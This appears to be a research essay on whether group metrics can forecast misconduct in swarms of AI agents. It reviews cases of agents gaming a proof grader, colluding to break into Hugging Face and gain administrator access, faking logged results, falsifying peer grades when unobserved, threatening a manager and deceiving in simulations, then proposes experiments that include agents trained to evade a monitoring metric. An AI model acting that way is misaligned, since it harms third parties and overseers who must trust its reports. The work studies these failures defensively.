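Researchers can count the members of a simulated community exactly, which makes it easier to monitor than a colony, where temperature is only a rough guide to strength. In other ways, agents may be harder to monitor. The theory covers gradual change. Proverbio and colleagues note that sudden shocks may give no warning, and one successful attack in a community of 25 is a sudden shock. An agent can also start to lie when the group is not near a tipping point, so there is no theoretical reason to expect slow recovery before deception. In the security-alert experiment, greater variability was a poor warning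 of capture.

### When a model is the judge

Reading thousands of logs by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often have a language model do it. *Human Values Matter* checked 30 randomly chosen windows of GPT-5's annotations and found no errors. That is reassuring, but it is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all windows. If few of the 30 contained deception, the check mostly showed that GPT-5 can recognise when deception is absent. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5 and the agents may share biases, and it treats the labels as descriptions of behaviour rather than intent.

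Some of those labels depend on how agents explain their actions. The paper's example of self-preservation is an agent that attacked a neighbour "for survival", and its example of power-seeking is an agent that attacked "for power". The second agent had been prompted to value power. A judge that relies on such explanations may partly be detecting words the researchers supplied.

Erisken and colleagues also had a model read the agents' written explanations and judge why they changed their moral ratings. It identified peer pressure as a common reason. But when an agent writes that it is joining the group's view, its explanation may not show whether it gave in to pressure or was convinced by an argument.

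In the default version of Manager Coercion Bench, the model being tested rates its own messages. A model that rated its threats as polite reminders would get a better score than one that rated them more accurately. The versions with a hidden ladder avoid this problem, so their scores are more trustworthy.

If deception is rare, most of a judge's flags may be wrong even when the judge is fairly accurate, as with the company's alarms in the earlier example. If well-coordinated groups send twice as many messages, they will receive about twice as many false flags, and coordination will seem to predict deception even if the two are unrelated. *Human Values Matter* reduces this risk by dividing its counts by the number of actions per agent.

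### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Compassion in Machine Learning could read the full reasoning of only one of its six models, DeepSeek V4 Pro. As manager, the model showed signs of recognising the test in 10 of 30 conversations, and in those it tended to threaten Atlas's existence. As a peer, it showed such signs in only 4 of 30, but made threats almost as often as it had as manager. Suspicion evidently did not make this model behave well, and may even have encouraged it to play a villain.

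The peer-protection study found the opposite. According to Kahn, some models graded their peers accurately when they believed people were watching and falsified the grades when they believed nobody was. Recognising a test can make a model's conduct look worse or better, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that the true rate is always higher than the measured one.

This could distort the measured rates of deception, collusion and power-seeking, and also any test of whether behavioural metrics predict them. Suppose more capable models coordinate better and also recognise tests more often. High coordination will then look like a sign of safety if recognising a test improves their conduct, or a sign of danger if it leads them to act out the scenario. Either pattern may not hold once the agents are deployed.

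Unnatural prompts can have a similar effect even when the model suspects nothing. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such wording, which businesses rarely use. Song says that her team's prompts did not contain it, so it does not obviously explain why models protected their peers.

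### Which studies tested a relation

Of the studies in the table, only the one on bees tested a group metric as a predictor of a separately observed harm.

| Study | Behaviour scored | How it was scored | Group metric recorded | Relation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, drones and market | False reports; high prices | Comparison with true values; a rule about prices | None separate from the outcome | No |
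| Huang and colleagues, majority and authority | Wrong decisions | Comparison with the correct answer | Share of agents on each side | Partly, for wrong decisions only |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | Threats; false claims of success | The model's own ratings by default; the known outcome of the task | None | No, but threats and false claims often occurred separately |
| Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, described by Kahn | Protecting other models from shutdown | Actions such as changed grades and copied files | None | No |
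| Erisken and colleagues | Moral judgements | Agents' ratings; a model judge for peer pressure | Convergence and peer pressure | No, groups compared only with single agents |
| *Human Values Matter* | Seven behaviours, including deception and power-seeking | GPT-5 | Population, inequality, output, communication, speed of recovery | No, values related to each separately |
| Proverbio and colleagues | Collapse of bee colonies | Observation of colonies | Slow recovery in hive temperature | Yes, with little predictive value |

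## Observations of agent swarms in research runs and incidents

Some swarms have cheated, colluded or seized unauthorised access when nobody was trying to provoke them, and detailed logs exist for a few of these cases. The logs record misconduct on a scale that small experiments rarely reach. But showing that behavioural metrics predict misconduct also requires data from swarms that behaved well, and people seldom investigate those.

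### Cheating and whistleblowing among mathematical agents

A Google DeepMind study of how a swarm collaborates on research became a case study of cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced the ban.

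In the first 57 minutes, the swarm genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the grader accepted the result. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The rate of accepted proofs therefore rose from about 0.65 a minute to about 1.26, so a metric of collective performance would have nearly doubled just as the work became worthless. The speed-up was suspicious because the remaining problems were presumably the harder ones, but an overseer hoping for a breakthrough could easily have mistaken it for one.

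Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, five did so after first refusing, 24 resisted and 62 never noticed it. The headline figure of 14% understates how readily the agents cheated, because only 38 of them knew about the flaw and 14 of those (37%) exploited it.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that some agents changed their minds about cheating after they saw fake proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning against it was a bluff. Each problem also closed as soon as one agent had solved it, so honest agents kept losing their work to agents that cheated and finished first.

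The agents that resisted used the same channels as those that cheated. The exploit spread through the library, which also let other agents audit the fake proofs. Private messages carried both the method and warnings about it. One agent told three peers that they had been swindled, and another denounced the cheating on the public board. A rise in the number of messages could have meant that cheating was spreading, that resistance was growing, or both.

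Counting complaints would have been more informative but would not have separated honest agents from cheats. Clark notes that some agents that started cheating also reported the flaw and suggested fixes. A useful metric would have had to compare what agents said with what they submitted.

According to The Next Web, the study shows that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. Lowering a coordination score carries the same risk of losing the agents' checks on one another. But The Next Web's claim seems too strong for the library, because most of the cheating spread through it. The audit also achieved little during the run, because agents could not remove fake proofs and nobody was reading their complaints. Comparing runs with and without each channel would show which channels did more harm than good.

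### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

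OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

About 58% of all the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but the share was over 90% among the 533 that were active on it as the attack spread. Of all the agents OpenAI launched, at most a few per cent joined. A forecast of the share of agents that will join an attack would have to specify which group of agents it covers.

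An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the way the test requires, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to generate correct answers within hours, but believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

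OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of them had acted on a shared false belief. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' hope that Hugging Face held solutions to their tasks. The agents gave several reasons for joining, so both motives could have been present.

The incident involved both collusion and power-seeking by the behavioural standards set out earlier. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart acted together and harmed a third party. They also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which was far more than their tasks required, though they apparently wanted it only to pass a test.

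The evidence on deception is less clear. Agents faked the recorded results of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), but all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer.

These judgements about motive rely on the agents' written reasoning, which was far too long for three people to read. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, so it may have made their conduct look better than it was.

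### What an observer could have measured beforehand

The attack began to spread rapidly on the morning of July 11. By then, an observer with access to the message board could have computed several group metrics.

The simplest metric is message volume. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. This was about two days before the attack took off. An observer of this test would not have needed a threshold, because the agents were not supposed to communicate at all. A company whose agents are meant to talk to one another would need to know how much communication is dangerous, which cannot be determined from this incident.

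The subject of the messages was more revealing than their number. In the first hours, agents mostly discussed finding valid solutions, but by July 10 they mostly discussed tricking the scorer. A metric that counted only explicit coordination would have missed much of this activity. Over the whole week, agents sent about ten messages sharing information or ideas for every one that Wijk and colleagues classified as coordination.

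An influence metric would have found an agent that organised much of the research into cheating, but not the agents that became the main coordinators of the attack. The agent it would have found sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

Deference may be the most promising thing to measure. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the others. A few acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little budget left. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers it an important question how readily agents will abandon their own task for a group's task. It also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to their deference. A test could repeatedly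 ask an agent to sacrifice its own task for the group's and record how much it would give up.

Wijk and colleagues calculated message rates, participation rates and chains of assignments to describe what had happened. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions on matters such as the agents' reasoning and collaboration, none of them about whether a metric could have given warning.

OpenAI had warnings. Its report says agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a group of agents using a message board and probing the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. The agents had a new board by July 8. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

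A number on a dashboard might not have changed this decision unless somebody already knew what it implied, and the implications of a board were not obvious either. The first board preceded the attack on another company by about eight weeks, so it would have been a poor sign that an attack was imminent. Clark describes another case, in mid-June, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. He does not report that they went on to attack anyone.

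### Five towns with different models

A simulation can provide the comparison group that a single incident lacks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days on a platform built by their company, Emergence AI. The agents could move around, trade credits, vote on proposals and publish articles. They could also punch one another, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade these acts, as well as deception.

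Four of the towns each ran a different model, and the fifth ran all four. Most of the models were versions chosen for their lower cost. Akkil and colleagues recorded eleven indicators for each town, including survival, social ties, inequality and two kinds of violation.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Actions that were violence, theft or arson | Verified deceptions | Votes in favour of proposals |
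|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 | between 55% and 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 | high, on few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 12 | near 55% |

The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson, but it had the most verified deception. Typically, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The Claude town would have ranked as the safest on public order alone.

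The Claude town's lead in deception is less secure than the table suggests. It had 18 deceptions over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent-day. The Grok agents were all dead within four days, so their four deceptions took place over at most 40 agent-days, a similar rate of at least 0.10. In the mixed town, another nine suspected deceptions could not be checked. If most of them were real, that town would have had more deceptions than the Claude town. However, Akkil and colleagues left out 11 further cases in the Claude town, in which agents spread falsehoods as part of declared experiments.

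A language model read every logged action and flagged suspected deceptions, which were then checked against the ledger and other records. Only 12 of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town were upheld. In some of the rejected cases, the agent had truthfully reported theft or arson. The same model might also have wrongly flagged some of the whistleblowers in the mathematics swarm if it had read that swarm's messages.

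Agents in the mixed town seem to have adapted to their neighbours. Grok agents committed violence, theft or arson in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and suggest that the surrounding majority restrained them. But two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 violations, while the third committed three. If agents running the same model in the same town can differ this much, a difference based on three Grok agents could easily be due to chance.

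Akkil and colleagues also suggest that early records might predict a town's fate, because the differences were visible within the first week. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they noticed the differences afterwards rather than using them to make a forecast. The Grok town had already died out by the end of the first week, so its "early" records include the outcome.

Each configuration ran several times with broadly similar results, but the published figures come from one representative run of each, which the company chose knowing how it had ended. Akkil and colleagues say the results illustrate what the platform can reveal and do not support causal claims or a ranking of models.

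### Whether safety carries over from agents to groups

The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes from the recent incidents that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a safe property that all its members have, or have a dangerous capability that none of them has alone. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. The agents also used one another's discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues believe that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time.

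The foundation is cautious about how much the agents influenced one another, because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade, which would help to explain why over 90% of the active agents joined the attack. It might also explain why the foundation knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the attack, whereas 24 of Google DeepMind's 100 agents resisted the cheating. Google DeepMind gave every agent access to its communication channels, so its agents did not have to go looking for one.

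The foundation also distinguishes two ways many agents can go wrong together. Agents can pass a bad idea to one another, or something in their shared environment can affect them all. ExploitGym's impossible tasks are arguably an example of the second, since they led many agents to cheat before the agents had contacted each other. A metric based on messages would miss this common cause, just as it would miss the security hole shared by 500 coding agents.

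The foundation argues that swarms will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members, which is relevant to power-seeking. The evidence for this is mixed, and the foundation acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face remained focused on passing their test.

Tests of single agents might still have predicted the attack. Researchers could have measured how often an agent joined an attack when different numbers of its peers had already joined, a method that predicted group outcomes in much simpler settings. The foundation argues that tests of one agent cannot show how a whole swarm would evolve. It may no longer be possible to check whether such tests would have predicted this attack, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

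### Why incidents alone cannot establish a link

Dramatic incidents attract investigators, while a swarm that exchanges thousands of messages and does nothing wrong rarely gets a report. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company runs 1,000 swarms and ten of them cause harm. Investigators examine those ten and find that eight had a high volume of messages. Whether volume is a warning sign depends on the 990 swarms that nobody examined:

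| Harmless swarms with high volume | Chance of harm, high volume | Chance of harm, low volume |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 990 (10%) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 792 of 990 (80%) | 1% | 1% |

The ten incident reports would be identical in both cases, so they cannot show whether volume is a valuable metric, as in the first case, or useless, as in the second. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack has the same gap on a smaller scale. It covers only agents that used the message board, so it cannot show how they differed from the tens of thousands that did not.

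The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Systematic logging would reduce the bias towards the most dramatic cases. But a log of incidents leaves out harmless swarms, so companies would also need to keep comparable records of a random sample of ordinary runs.

Another problem is that someone who already knows the outcome can search for a metric that fits it. In Emergence World, for example, the town with the highest approval of proposals among the three with survivors also had the most verified deception. This is weak evidence that excessive agreement is a warning sign, because nine of the eleven indicators do not count violations. Even if all nine were unrelated to deception and to one another, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them ranked the most deceptive of the five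 towns first.

The number of agents can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,200 agents on the message board were reading the same messages and reacting to the same discoveries, so they were not independent and together provide only one test of whether a metric predicts that a swarm will attack another company.

### Testing metrics on released logs

Akkil and colleagues have published their prompts, settings and the logs of their representative runs, including votes and the agents' actions, so outsiders could test a metric without running new swarms. A researcher could choose a metric and a forecasting rule, apply them to the first five days of a run, and check whether they predict fraud in the remaining ten. Fraud can be identified from the ledger, so the metric and the outcome would not depend on the same judge.

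The published results already show which towns had the most deception, so these five runs can be used to develop a metric but not to test it fairly. The repeat runs would be better for testing, and the company could release their early logs first and the rest only after researchers had recorded their forecasts. A metric would also have to predict better than simply knowing which model the agents ran, because rates of violence and theft in the towns varied largely by model.

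Releasing the Hugging Face records would be harder, since the messages contain stolen credentials and working attack methods. But OpenAI could publish only the time, sender, recipient and type of each message. Those fields would be enough to calculate message volume, how concentrated influence was and how quickly new agents joined. To be useful as a test, the release would also need to cover the earlier message boards and comparable evaluations without an attack.

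Even then, some metrics would be more trustworthy than others. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of messages and actions, and an influence metric can be wrong if two messages are in the wrong order. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the message board's records. The faked results in the transcripts are a more serious problem, because a group metric calculated from the transcripts would partly depend on what the agents chose to record.

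## How a demonstration could be designed

*Human Values Matter* recorded group metrics and harmful conduct in the same simulated communities but did not compare them. The research programme below would make that comparison. Sources are named for the parts that come from published work. The rest, including the example task, the crossed design, the sample sizes and the criteria for success, is new and untested.

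### Learning what a property does

A demonstration could start from a proposal by Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation to study the properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that put it at a disadvantage or how easily others can exploit it. Tilli suggests this as an alternative to the classic games researchers often use to study cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other.

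Some of this work would establish how a property affects the outcomes when agents interact. For example, Tilli cites an experiment in which considering "what if everybody does that?" led to more sustainable outcomes. Other work would use many different tasks to measure how strongly a particular agent has the property. Simulations would then test whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes.

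Her objections to the games also apply to tests of group metrics. Results from a simple game may not generalise, and a complex game makes it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Small changes in framing can alter what agents do. Well-known games are probably in the training data, and agents may recognise an artificial scenario as a test.

An agent can also look cooperative because it reasons poorly about strategy. Suppose two players get 3 points each for cooperating, but a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. An agent that doesn't notice the 5-point option will cooperate every time and look trustworthy, but a more capable model may behave differently. Similarly, a group might never collude because its members can't organise it.

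Tilli's workshop paper *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) includes properties that appear only in relation to other agents. Most group metrics measure such properties, so her method extends to them. For example, researchers would find out how coordination affects the rate of harm, measure coordination in a new group, and predict how often that group causes harm. Tilli acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define each property, and that a bad definition could make earlier results obsolete.

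### Building up validity in stages

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published advice on testing groups of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish five kinds of validity. For a coordination metric, they would require the following:

| Kind of validity | What it requires |
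|---|---|
| Content | The tests cover the situations that deployed groups will meet, such as missing information and time pressure |
| Criterion | Readings taken before deployment predict what happens afterwards |
| Construct | The metric measures coordination rather than, for example, how many messages express agreement |
| External | Results from simulations hold in real settings |
| Consequential | The testers have considered what happens if people rely on the metric and it is wrong |

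Reid and colleagues recommend gathering this evidence in four stages. Testers start with simplified simulations, then move to a realistic but isolated environment, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If two stages give conflicting results, testers investigate before going further. A pilot can mislead too, because the extra oversight may hide coordination problems that appear once that oversight is reduced.

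Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 2% becomes 6%. But a rate of zero remains zero whatever the factor, so for rare harms it is safer to multiply the highest rate consistent with the data.

This advice mainly concerns unreliable agents within one organisation. Deceptive agents are a harder case because they might behave well in the early stages and badly later. The programme below covers the first two stages, which need the fewest resources and do the least damage if something goes wrong.

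### One metric, one behaviour and known aims

Suppose teams of six agents write software for a person who sees only their final report. The harmful behaviour is concealment, which a run counts as showing if an agent tells the person that the tests passed after its own log recorded a failure, and no teammate corrects the claim before the team submits its work. A program can check this by comparing the report with the log, so the researchers don't need a language model as a judge.

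The metric is the handover rate, the share of requests between agents that the recipient carries out without duplicating or breaking a teammate's work. The researchers calculate it from the first hour of each run and count only concealment that happens later. Otherwise, the metric might only reflect harm that had already begun.

To interpret the results, the researchers also need some groups whose aims they know. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents hidden aims in simulated teams that transferred hospital patients, assigned software jobs or scheduled meetings. Each task has a score for the whole team, so they could calculate how much a coalition lowered that score and whether its members did better than everyone else. A language model separately rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

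They compared these teams with teams that had no secret channel. When two agents had a secret channel and instructions to maximise their own joint reward, their advantage over the others rose in 15 of 19 models, and the collusion rating also rose by at least one point in 15. When the agents had the channel but no such instructions, their advantage rose in 11 models and the rating rose by at least one point in only two. Eleven of 19 is weak evidence that the channel alone caused collusion, because a channel with no effect would produce a result at least that high about one time in three.

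The models whose agents gained the largest advantage were not the ones whose messages looked most collusive. The correlation between advantage and how collusive the messages were rated was −0.14 with the instructions and −0.24 without them, and with 19 models neither is distinguishable from zero. This is a good reason to score concealment from actions, since a study that scored only messages could reach a different conclusion about the same agents.

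A measure of agents' actions can also miss collusion if it is too broad. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without changing the team's overall result. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, these teams performed about as well as benign ones, so a measure of team performance would have missed the collusion.

These experiments cost about $2,000 in total, and most used only five random starting points, so later ones could be much larger. A more basic limitation is that an agent following an instruction to collude may behave differently from one that acquired the same aim in training. The software experiment should therefore create harmful aims in several ways, such as by instruction, by further training and by rewarding agents only for reports of success. A metric that worked only on instructed agents might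 be detecting the wording of the instruction.

### Crossing coordination with aims

The researchers then combine high and low coordination with benign and harmful aims, which gives four kinds of team. High-coordination teams get a shared log of who is doing what, while low-coordination teams get no log and receive their messages after a delay. The researchers check that the handover rates really differ, then compare how often each kind of team conceals a failure. Some possible results, with invented numbers, are:

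| Pattern | Benign aim, low coordination | Benign aim, high coordination | Harmful aim, low coordination | Harmful aim, high coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination makes no difference | 1% | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Coordination helps teams carry out harmful aims | 1% | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| Coordination helps teammates catch concealment | 5% | 1% | 40% | 20% |

In the second pattern, coordination raises the rate of concealment by 40 percentage points in teams with a harmful aim and has no effect on it in other teams. A company that saw this pattern would need to know a team's aim to interpret a high coordination score. In the third pattern, high coordination is a good sign, and restricting the agents' messages would make matters worse.

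However, a crossed experiment can't show whether teams with harmful aims tend to coordinate more when left alone, because the researchers set coordination and aims separately. To test this, they also need runs in which they assign the aims but let the agents coordinate as they like. If the two kinds of team have the same handover rates in these runs, the metric may indicate how much damage a harmful team could do, but not which teams are harmful.

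### Changing the metric by intervention

Both interventions, the shared log and the delayed messages, could affect concealment in more than one way. Delaying messages, for example, reduces coordination and gives teammates less time to correct a false report. If concealment rises, the researchers won't know which effect caused it.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs, and let only some of the populations see how many recommendations each song already had. Where the counts were visible, recommendations became extreme and unpredictable, and they increasingly diverged from the songs' intrinsic appeal. The task was otherwise the same, so seeing others' choices must have caused the difference. Choosing a popular song isn't harmful conduct, but the same kind of comparison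 would work for studying concealment.

Most evaluations do not make such comparisons. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 44 security evaluations and benchmarks for multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied attacks with a single-agent counterpart, six compared the group with a single agent. Thirty-six, including some of the same works, studied effects with no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of those varied the relation between agents that they were studying. Evaluations without either comparison may show that an attack succeeds against a group, but not whether interaction between the agents made it worse.

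The software experiment should change the handover rate in at least three ways, for example with the shared log, clearer roles and faster messages. If concealment changes by a similar amount for every ten-point rise in the rate, whichever intervention caused the rise, coordination probably explains the change. If concealment changes only with faster messages, message speed is a better explanation. Statisticians could then apply a version of Prentice's criteria by checking whether the kind of intervention still predicts concealment after they account for the handover rate.

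Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents an extra way to talk. A comparison team with an extra public channel would separate the two effects, and the software experiment would need the same control if it used private messages.

### Sealing the forecasts and the analysis

Once the researchers have developed the metric, they test it by recording a rule in advance, such as "a team with a handover rate above 0.7 in its first hour will conceal a failure", and applying it to new runs. Magistrali and Shani sealed their forecasts of how often agents would dismiss a security alert, and the same procedure would work here.

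The researchers should also seal the code that analyses the results. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily an honest analysis can go wrong. Murtuza used public records of the German wiki that agents had used as a message board to test whether different agents tended to edit the same page within 24 hours of each other. He counted such pairs of edits, then shuffled the agents' names 2,000 times to estimate how many would occur by chance.

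The first version of the analysis found strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005), but the code had removed every pair of edits by the same agent before the shuffling. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore by different agents, the highest count possible, so the result would have looked significant whatever the agents had done. In the corrected analysis, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs were by different agents, which is lower than chance would produce. Agents mostly made several edits in a row to their own pages.

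The agents' messages show that they did coordinate, and Murtuza cautions that the corrected test could miss a moderate amount of coordination. Another error was in the search for messages, which at first used ordinary words such as "reply" and "contact" and identified 33 of 13,692 edits as communication. After Murtuza read samples and added the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay", the search identified 4,320.

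Murtuza's checklist for avoiding such errors includes building the comparison set before using the agents' identities, reporting the direction of any effect, and checking samples by hand. For the software experiment, the researchers could also run the sealed code on fake data in which handover rates and concealment are unrelated. If the code reports a link, they will have found a bug before analysing the real data.

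### Baselines the metric has to beat

A forecast based on the handover rate is useful only if it is more accurate than forecasts the company could make more easily. The simplest baseline predicts the average rate of concealment for every team. A second predicts concealment from the model's general capability alone.

The third is a single-agent baseline. It is based on telling one agent how many of its teammates have concealed a failed test, varying that number, and measuring how often the agent conceals one too. It should cover teams of several sizes, because the number of contacts mattered in the cascades that Baumann and Starnini studied.

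Direct monitoring of actions is the hardest baseline for the handover rate to beat. In this example, a program that compares the report with the log detects every concealed failure, so a company with complete logs wouldn't need the handover rate to find them. The metric could still be useful if it gave an earlier warning or worked when logs were missing. A fair test would therefore compare it with a monitor that sees the same first hour and looks for suspicious actions, such as deleting a failing test.

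The scoring rule also affects the comparison. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If 2% of runs are harmful, always forecasting 2% scores 0.0196. The informative alarm in the earlier example, which caught 80% of harmful deployments and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, would score about 0.0177. That is only about a tenth lower, although the alarm cut the company's expected loss by more than half. For a rare harm, the researchers should also seal a scoring rule based on the loss from each kind of mistake.

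### How many runs the test needs

If teams conceal a failure in 2% of ordinary runs, the researchers need about 1,500 runs to observe 30 harmful ones:

30 / 0.02 = 1,500

Thirty harmful runs are enough for a rough estimate of the share that the metric flags. If it flagged 24 of them, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 92%. If there were only five harmful runs and it flagged four, also 80%, the interval would run from about 28% to over 99%.

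A small experiment with no harmful runs is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so a clean record over 300 runs still allows a rate near 1%. For a company with 10,000 deployments, that could mean 100 harmful ones. With a safety factor of 3, the company should plan for a rate of up to 3%.

Comparing the metric with a single-agent baseline takes more data. Suppose both raise the same number of false alarms, but the metric catches 24 of the 30 harmful runs and the baseline catches 20. If the metric alone caught six of those runs and the baseline alone caught two, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size would require about 110 harmful runs, or 5,500 runs in total.

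The crossed experiment can be smaller where harm is common. About 25 runs of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% rate of concealment from a 60% rate. But if 25 benign runs showed no concealment, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%, so the benign teams need hundreds of runs.

Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because teammates influence one another. If each run cost $20, 5,500 runs would cost $110,000, which is within the $300,000 limit for the smaller grants in the 2026 funding call, though long tasks could cost far more.

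One way to reduce the cost is to query the models less often. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models write a strategy as a program at the start instead of making a new decision in every round. This makes it affordable to study groups of hundreds and lets developers read a strategy before they use it. But the method is poorly suited to studying concealment, which may develop as agents react to events they did not anticipate when they wrote their strategies.

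### Raising the rate of harm artificially

The researchers could also save money by making harm more frequent. They could give teams impossible tests, tighten deadlines or reward only reports of success. If concealment then occurred in 20% of runs, collecting 110 harmful runs would take 550 attempts instead of 5,500. Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests for rare failures, rather than many repeats of ordinary simulations.

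This design makes the test less realistic. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 67% of alarms would be correct when 20% of runs are harmful, but only 14% when 2% are. Researchers can correct for this difference arithmetically, provided the metric catches the same share of harmful runs in both cases.

That share may change with the level of pressure. Each agent might conceal a failure by itself under strong pressure, whereas under ordinary pressure concealment might spread only when one agent persuades another. The handover rate might predict concealment much better when it spreads by persuasion. Extreme pressure also makes agents more likely to recognise the test.

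A reasonable compromise is to run the experiment at several levels of pressure, with concealment in perhaps 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of runs. If the metric catches about 80% of the harmful runs at every level, it will probably do the same when concealment occurs in only 2% of runs. The researchers should record that prediction in advance, then check it with 1,500 ordinary runs. If the share of harmful runs caught falls from 80% to 60% to 40% as the pressure eases, results from high-pressure tests don't justify using the metric in ordinary work.

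### New models, tasks and sizes

The researchers next apply the sealed rule to models, tasks and team sizes that they didn't use to develop it. They might develop it on software teams of six agents running three models, then test it on two other models, on hospital scheduling and on teams of 24. They change one of these at a time to see which changes make the rule fail, then change all three together in a final test.

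Thousands of runs with one model can show precisely how well the rule works on that model, but they provide little evidence about whether it will work on the next. Each model counts as one observation when testing whether the rule works on new models. Success on two new models would be encouraging, and success on ten from several developers would be much stronger evidence.

The tests should also let agents join and leave. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 evaluations they audited used groups with fixed membership, whereas deployed systems can start new agents while running. A handover rate might be uninformative if half the agents have just joined.

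### Optimising agents against the metric

Finally, the researchers create an incentive, in an isolated environment, to score well on the metric, to see how badly Goodhart's law affects it.

Researchers can begin by imitating a company that prefers designs whose scores look safe. From 100 team designs, they select the ten with the lowest handover rates and measure concealment in new runs. They then train agents with a reward for low handover rates and measure concealment again. Finally, they tell teams with a harmful aim how the metric works and ask them to avoid detection, much as Nakamura and colleagues asked coalitions to leave overall performance unchanged.

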